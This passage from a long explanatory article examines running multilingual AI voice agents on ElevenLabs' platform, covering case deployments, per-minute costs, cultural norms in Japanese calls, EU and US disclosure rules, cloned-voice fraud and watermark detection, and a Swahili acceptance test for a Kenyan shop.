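The first is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a customer's own data. ElevenLabs promised to offer this "in the coming months" for its voice models and certain open-source language models. A Kenyan bank with thousands of recorded calls could perhaps use them to adapt a model to the way its customers mix Swahili and English. A company just entering Kenya would have no such recordings, although it might need fine-tuning more.

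ElevenLabs also previewed Interaction Engine, a system that handles turn-taking and interruptions. It can use different language models for different parts of a conversation, such as a cheaper one to find out what the caller needs and a frontier model for complex tasks. This could save money, but a cheaper model that sorts English calls reliably might send Swahili callers to the wrong place. Companies should test how well the cheaper model sorts calls in each language.

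The third, Memory, will let an agent remember a returning customer's preferences. Murphy gives the example of a customer who prefers Spanish. The agent could then use Spanish on later calls without detecting it again. But Memory works only for customers whose identity the company has confirmed, so a caller may still have to answer the security questions in the agent's default language.

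## What does it take to run voice agents in many countries?

Companies already run voice agents in several languages on a large scale. ElevenAgents handles more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February 2026, according to ElevenLabs (2026). But most published results come from ElevenLabs, its customers or their other suppliers, and none of the results below can be credited to v4.

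### What existing deployments have achieved

Meesho, an Indian online marketplace, launched a voice bot in Hindi and English in late 2024. The bot uses ElevenLabs' TTS and takes more than 60,000 calls a day, according to ElevenLabs. Inc42's *Meesho Launches AI Voice Bot For Post-Order Queries* reports that a month after the launch, Meesho's technology chief said the bot had cut the cost of a customer call by 75%, although it was taking less than half of all calls. Deccan Herald's *Meesho launches GenAI-powered voice bot to provide 24x7 customer support* gives a resolution rate of 95%. Both percentages come from Meesho, and a "resolved" call could be one that ended without a transfer.

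Meesho planned to add Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil. Of those six, ElevenLabs' fast models at the time supported only Tamil, which may be why ElevenLabs' account mentions only Hindi and English. Business Standard's *AI drives 70% of orders on ecom platform Meesho via personalised ranking* (2026) reports that Meesho's support agent, Chorus, was handling 60% of user queries by October 2026, but doesn't name Chorus's languages or speech models.

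Cars24, which sells used cars in India, the United Arab Emirates and Australia, runs agents in 13 languages. It has automated 25% of its calls and halved its calling costs, according to ElevenLabs' *How Cars24 Automates 3+ Million Minutes of Sales Calls with Voice AI*, a summary of a talk by Cars24's head of AI. The agents first used Flash v2.5 and then v3, so these results predate v4. ElevenLabs doesn't name the 13 languages, but Flash v2.5 supports only two of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, so the agents probably couldn't speak many of the 13 until Cars24 switched to v3.

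Some of the other Cars24 figures are hard to interpret. ElevenLabs says in its summary of the talk that voice AI assisted nearly half of sales, but in a separate customer story it seems to use the same share for sales that involved any phone call, including calls by Cars24's 1,300 human agents. The 3 million minutes are probably a running total, since OpenAI (2026), which supplies Cars24's language models, put the volume at just over 1 million minutes a month in July. ElevenLabs also attributes a 30–40% rise in conversions to a 30–40% cut in response time, but describes no controlled comparison.

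KPN, the largest Dutch telecom company, receives about 5 million customer calls a year and wants AI to handle 10–20% of them, or 500,000 to 1 million, by 2027. KPN's chief information officer also speaks of agents "dealing with over 100,000 customers a week", or about 5 million a year, which would be all of its calls. He may be counting everyone whose identity an agent checks before a person takes over. Both figures come from McKinsey's *Reimagining customer interactions to boost connectivity*, which reports rising customer satisfaction without giving a number and doesn't name the speech supplier or the languages. McKinsey advised KPN on the project.

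Murphy lists KPN among the companies using ElevenAgents. TelecomTV's *Strategic partnership between KPN and ElevenLabs brings voice AI to the Netherlands* notes that KPN also owns part of ElevenLabs through its investment arm. Its choice of supplier is therefore weaker evidence of quality than an unconnected company's would be. Flash v2.5 already supported Dutch, so KPN didn't need v4 to serve its home market.

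The evidence from Kenya is closer to the languages where v4's quality is least certain, but it doesn't appear to involve ElevenLabs. Farmer.AI answers farming questions by phone in English and Swahili. Gooey.AI, which built the service, reports in *Voice-based Farmer.AI* that it has served more than 1,800 farmers, who have sent 17,000 messages and given more than 6,700 positive ratings. Some of those messages may not have been spoken, because the Kenyan pilot began in 2025 with text messages and WhatsApp (Safaricom, 2025). Gooey.AI names Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model but doesn't name the speech models. For a sister service in Malawi, Gooey.AI regularly switches to newer open-source speech recognition, according to NVIDIA.

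In a smaller Kenyan trial, the start-up MsingiAI spent a week testing its voice agent Nia with farmers in Busia and Ahero, who called from ordinary phones and could switch between Swahili and English. The developers recorded trouble with background noise and occasional invented answers, according to *肯亞語音AI試接農民電話，混語與口音考驗辨識* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. In response, they had Nia ask again when it hadn't heard something clearly.

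Farmers can still be quite happy with such services. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five of them in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A study of 800 farmers found a net promoter score of about 60, meaning the share who would warmly recommend the service exceeded the share who wouldn't by about 60 percentage points. People with no other quick source of advice may be more forgiving than telecom customers in Amsterdam.

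### What a spoken minute costs

For two weeks after the launch, ElevenLabs charged $22 per million characters for v4 and $11 for v4 Turbo. The list prices are now $80 and $40, according to ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs*. A company that based its budget on a trial in early October would therefore pay about 3.6 times its estimate for TTS. v4 Turbo costs the same per character as Flash v2.5, so staying with the older model doesn't save money.

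ElevenLabs treats 1,000 characters as about a minute of speech. That is roughly right for English, since 150 words a minute at six characters each, including the space, is 900 characters. In Chinese, each character normally stands for a syllable, so someone speaking Mandarin at four syllables a second uses 240 characters a minute. ElevenLabs lists no separate rate for Chinese, so a minute of Mandarin should cost about a quarter as much as a minute of English.

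| Cost per minute | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed characters per spoken minute | 900 | 240 |
| v4, per minute of speech | $0.072 | $0.019 |
| v4 Turbo, per minute of speech | $0.036 | $0.010 |
| v4 Turbo and Scribe v3 Live, per minute of call | $0.022 | $0.008 |
| ElevenAgents, per minute of call | $0.080 | $0.080 |

The fourth row assumes that the agent speaks for half the call, and adds live transcription at $0.22 an hour. Japanese text is also compact, though the saving depends on how much is written in kanji, the characters borrowed from Chinese. A company can replace these assumptions with its own measurements by timing a few of its scripts.

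ElevenLabs charges 8 cents for each additional minute of an ElevenAgents call in any language, so the script doesn't affect the price. A company would also have to pay its own engineers to build and maintain the connections if it bought the speech models separately, as the table might suggest, especially for Chinese. When Cars24 connected the same underlying models itself, its agents took more than a second to respond. ElevenAgents cut that delay by 30–40%.

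The 8 cents don't cover the language model or phone charges. ElevenLabs passes on the cost of the language model separately, according to its *How much does ElevenAgents cost?*, and that cost rises in languages that need more tokens. Phone charges depend on the country and the type of number called, according to Twilio (2026). ElevenLabs bills for the whole time the line is connected but discounts silences longer than 10 seconds by 95%, so a caller who goes to look for a contract number adds little to the bill.

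Misunderstandings also raise the cost. Suppose a company handles 10,000 four-minute calls a month in one language. At 8 cents a minute, those calls cost $3,200. If the agent has to keep asking callers to repeat themselves and the average call grows to five minutes, the bill rises to $4,000. In Kenya, Nia's callers paid for the call out of their own phone credit, so longer calls would have cost them more too.

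Busy services also need capacity for simultaneous calls. ElevenLabs' standard plans allow 4 to 40, and calls above the limit cost 16 cents a minute. If Meesho's 60,000 daily calls lasted two minutes each and arrived evenly over 12 hours, about 167 would be in progress at any moment. A service of that size needs an enterprise contract at a price negotiated with ElevenLabs. Serving several countries can lower the peak number of simultaneous calls, because people in Manila, Nairobi and Mexico City call most at different hours.

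### Why correct speech isn't enough

On 16 November 2026, ElevenLabs announced that it was buying Kotoba, a Japanese voice AI company. It expected to complete the purchase before the end of the year, subject to regulators' approval. Noriyuki Kojima and Jungo Kasai founded Kotoba in 2023. Its model, Koto, can transcribe and speak Japanese, and can interpret while someone is still talking. Salesforce's voice agents use it for Japanese conversations.

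ElevenLabs' models could already speak Japanese in 2023, so the company didn't need the purchase to add the language. ElevenLabs (2026) explains the purchase partly by describing how people talk in Japan. Speakers often leave out the subject or object of a sentence, avoid saying "no" directly, and choose different words depending on who is listening. A pause tends to mean someone is thinking. Japanese has a phrase, *kūki o yomu* ("reading the air"), for picking up on what people leave unsaid.

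An agent with perfect pronunciation could still mishandle any of these habits. If it offers a delivery on Thursday morning and the caller replies "Sore wa chotto…" ("That's a little…"), she has refused. An agent that treats this as mild hesitation may press her to accept. If it fills her next silence with another offer, it will seem pushy. It should also address her as "Tanaka-sama", as a Japanese business would, rather than the more ordinary "Tanaka-san".

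Most of this depends on the language model and the turn-taking system, so a better TTS model can't fix it. The voice still has to match the words, since a cheerful tone would spoil a formal apology. According to ElevenLabs, apologies are common in Japan partly because they carry little liability. A company whose Japanese agent used a script from cautious American lawyers could therefore sound cold, and those lawyers might object to a Japanese script translated into English.

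The purchase is also meant to help ElevenLabs expand in Japan, a large market where it plans to hire sales leaders and invest in local infrastructure. But Piotr Dąbkowski, its technology chief, said Kotoba's research would improve Japanese in everything the company builds. If Japanese still needs that work despite having so much recorded speech, voice agents are unlikely to handle local manners any better in Lingala or Khmer. ElevenLabs can't buy a specialist laboratory for each of more than 90 languages, so its customers will have to supply much of that cultural knowledge themselves.

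Companies can start with the agent's instructions. A native speaker who has worked in customer service could write the greeting, several ways to decline a request, and the rules for addressing callers. Translating the English instructions would miss these, because an English script wouldn't need to include them.

### Disclosure, consent and data rules

A company also has to follow different laws in each country, and it should have a local lawyer confirm the current rules before launch. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required that people be told they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction, unless it is obvious. Cars24's agents confirm that they are virtual assistants when a customer asks, which would probably be too late for a European caller who had mistaken the voice for a person's.

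The easiest solution is to put the disclosure in the greeting. The disclosure has to be in the caller's language, so a native speaker should check it in every language preset. For example, "virtual assistant" may not be clear enough in a language where the same words could describe a person working from home.

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a form that software can detect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extra time for this duty, but only for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026. Eleven v4 came out eight weeks after that date, so it is unlikely to qualify. The marking duty falls mainly on ElevenLabs, but a company that uses a clone of a real person's voice may have to tell listeners that the audio is artificial. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever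 is higher.

The United States regulates AI voice calls mainly by requiring consent. In February 2024, weeks after a robocall imitated President Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Companies therefore generally need a person's consent before calling them with an AI voice, and the commission's rules require written consent for marketing calls. People can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided that district courts don't have to accept the commission's reading of this law, so courts may reach different conclusions about AI voices.

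This ruling matters most for agents that make calls, since someone who phones a company has chosen to do so. Cars24 sensibly calls only people who have already entered its sales process, but browsing a car listing wouldn't amount to consent in the United States. State law can add duties for incoming calls too. California, for example, requires everyone on a confidential call to agree to a recording, and a caller can't meaningfully agree to a notice in a language she doesn't understand.

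Rules on where data can be stored or sent depend on the type of data as well as the country. Under EU law, a company can send personal data, including voice recordings, outside the European Economic Area only if the destination has adequate protection or the company adds safeguards such as approved contract terms. India's central bank requires payment companies to store payment data in India. An agent that takes card payments there may therefore need a different setup from one that only books appointments.

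A single call can pass through many companies' servers. Cars24 uses ElevenLabs for speech, OpenAI for language models, a separate database, and phone providers including Twilio, Exotel and Plivo. A company with a similar system would have to ask each supplier where it processes and stores the data. Moving everything to one region may slow the agent down for callers elsewhere.

Some of ElevenLabs' privacy features limit what data suppliers keep, not where they process it. Its Zero Retention Mode is available to enterprise customers for Realtime Translation, among other products. Since 2 November, customers have also been able to have sensitive details removed from live transcripts. But as Releasebot shows, the message containing the cleaned transcript also includes the original text, so a company that saves the whole message would still store the details it meant to remove.

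### Fraud with cloned voices

More languages also let fraudsters deceive more people. Clumsy grammar or a foreign accent used to give some of them away. Language models have largely fixed the grammar, and ElevenLabs now promises a native accent in any supported language from as little as ten seconds of someone's speech. If v4 works as advertised, a fraudster with a short English clip of an executive could call her company's Warsaw office in her voice, speaking fluent Polish.

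Voice fraud outside English is already a serious problem. In February 2025, callers imitating the voice of Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, asked wealthy business people for money, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, transferred nearly €1 million. Voice tools have supported Italian longer than most languages. Speakers of newly supported languages may be less prepared, because they have had little reason to doubt a familiar voice.

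Fraudsters can imitate the voice of a company's agent to call customers, and they can imitate customers' voices to get past its security checks. Customer verification was among the first tasks KPN chose for its agents. Any agent that verifies customers should rely on something other than the sound of the voice, such as a code sent to the customer's registered phone.

ElevenLabs says its safeguards fall into three groups, which are moderating generated content, penalizing misuse, and showing where audio came from. Moderation has to work in every supported language, since a filter that detects a fake bank call in English may miss the same script in Somali. Consent is another weak point. In March 2025, Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four companies, including ElevenLabs, relied on customers ticking a box to confirm that they had the right to clone a voice.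 That was well before v4, and ElevenLabs may have tightened its checks since.

On 17 November 2026, ElevenLabs released a test version of an API that checks whether an audio file contains its watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. If it finds one, the API can also report which product and model made the audio, and when. It never reveals the text prompt or the customer's account. A bank with a recording of a suspicious call could use the API to establish that ElevenLabs' software produced the voice, then give the generation's ID to ElevenLabs or the police.

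The watermark is part of the sound, so it should work equally well in Polish and Somali. But failing to detect it doesn't prove that a person was speaking, because a fraudster could have used another company's model or damaged the watermark. Phone lines discard part of the sound, and ElevenLabs' release note doesn't give a detection rate for recorded calls. The API also can't help someone decide during a call whether to trust the voice.

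Detectors of fake speech try to fill that gap by looking for traces of any synthetic voice, but developers have trained most of them on English. Marek, Kawa and Syga tested such detectors in other languages for *Are audio DeepFake detection models polyglots?* (2024). The detectors' accuracy varied considerably between languages, and training only on English made them less effective. The study is older than v4, and detectors often perform poorly on voices from models that weren't in their training data. A detector that works well in English may therefore not protect a bank's Swahili-speaking customers.

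### An acceptance test for one new language

A Kenyan online shop that wants to add Swahili to an agent that already works in English can't rely on published accuracy scores. One research model got only 3.24% of words wrong in Swahili, but 蕃新聞 points out that the test came from Common Voice, a collection made up largely of sentences read aloud. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reports that open-source transcription in India got half or more of farmers' words wrong because of dialects, slang and noise. In response, the company involved collected real conversations from farms.

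The shop should do the same on a smaller scale, using recordings of its own callers, with their consent. The pass marks below are suggestions for a shop where most mistakes delay a parcel. A hospital would need stricter ones.

| What to test | How | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Ten native speakers hear 200 clips over a phone line and write down the name, number or address in each | 196 correct |
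| Naturalness | They rate the clips from 1 to 5, with unlabeled human recordings mixed in | Average within 0.5 points of the human recordings |
| Understanding | The agent transcribes 200 recordings of real callers, each with one key detail | 190 details correct |
| Whole calls | Native speakers make 100 calls from ordinary phones, some in noisy places | 90 resolved, with no payment or cancellation the caller didn't confirm |
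| Transfer | Callers ask for a person in 20 different ways | All 20 reach a Swahili speaker |

The key details should be the ones that change what the agent does. In Swahili, "nimelipa" means "I have paid" and "sijalipa" means "I haven't paid", so a mistake in a couple of syllables reverses the answer. Times need special care because Swahili speakers usually count the hours from dawn. "Saa tatu asubuhi" literally means "hour three in the morning" but refers to nine o'clock, so an agent that translated it word for word would send the courier six hours early.

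The shop should score place names and numbers separately, since an average over all words can look good despite repeated failures on them. Many Kenyan customers also give a landmark, such as a petrol station in Kilimani, instead of a street address. The testers should mix Swahili and English as they normally would, and sometimes correct themselves halfway through a sentence. The shop should keep the audio, transcript and reply from each test so it can trace mistakes.

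If 196 of 200 clips (98%) are correct, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to 99%. If 100 test calls produce no wrong cancellations, up to about 3% of future calls could still end in one. The agent should therefore read back any payment, cancellation or change of address and wait for a clear yes.

After the test, the shop can introduce the agent gradually. Cars24 gives a new agent 5% of calls, then 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and waits two days at each stage. This schedule works for a company with many calls, but if the shop gets 200 Swahili calls a day, 5% for two days is only 20 calls. A fault that affects one call in 20 would have a 36% chance of not appearing in them. The shop would need 59 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, so it should set a minimum number of calls for each stage instead of a number of days.

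Someone who reads Swahili also has to review the results. KPN's team reviewed transcripts of up to 100 real calls each day, changed the agent's instructions in the afternoon and released the new version by evening. A shop with fewer calls could review all of them at first. It should repeat at least part of the acceptance test whenever it changes the voice, the transcriber or the language model.

The transfer test requires a perfect score because a caller whom the agent can't understand has no other way to get help. The agent has to recognize when a caller asks for "mtu" (a person) or "meneja" (a manager), or just becomes angry. The employee who answers needs to speak Swahili and see what the caller has already said. Outside that employee's working hours, the agent should offer a callback at a specific time. If the shop has nobody who can make that call in Swahili, it should hire someone before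 it switches the agent on.
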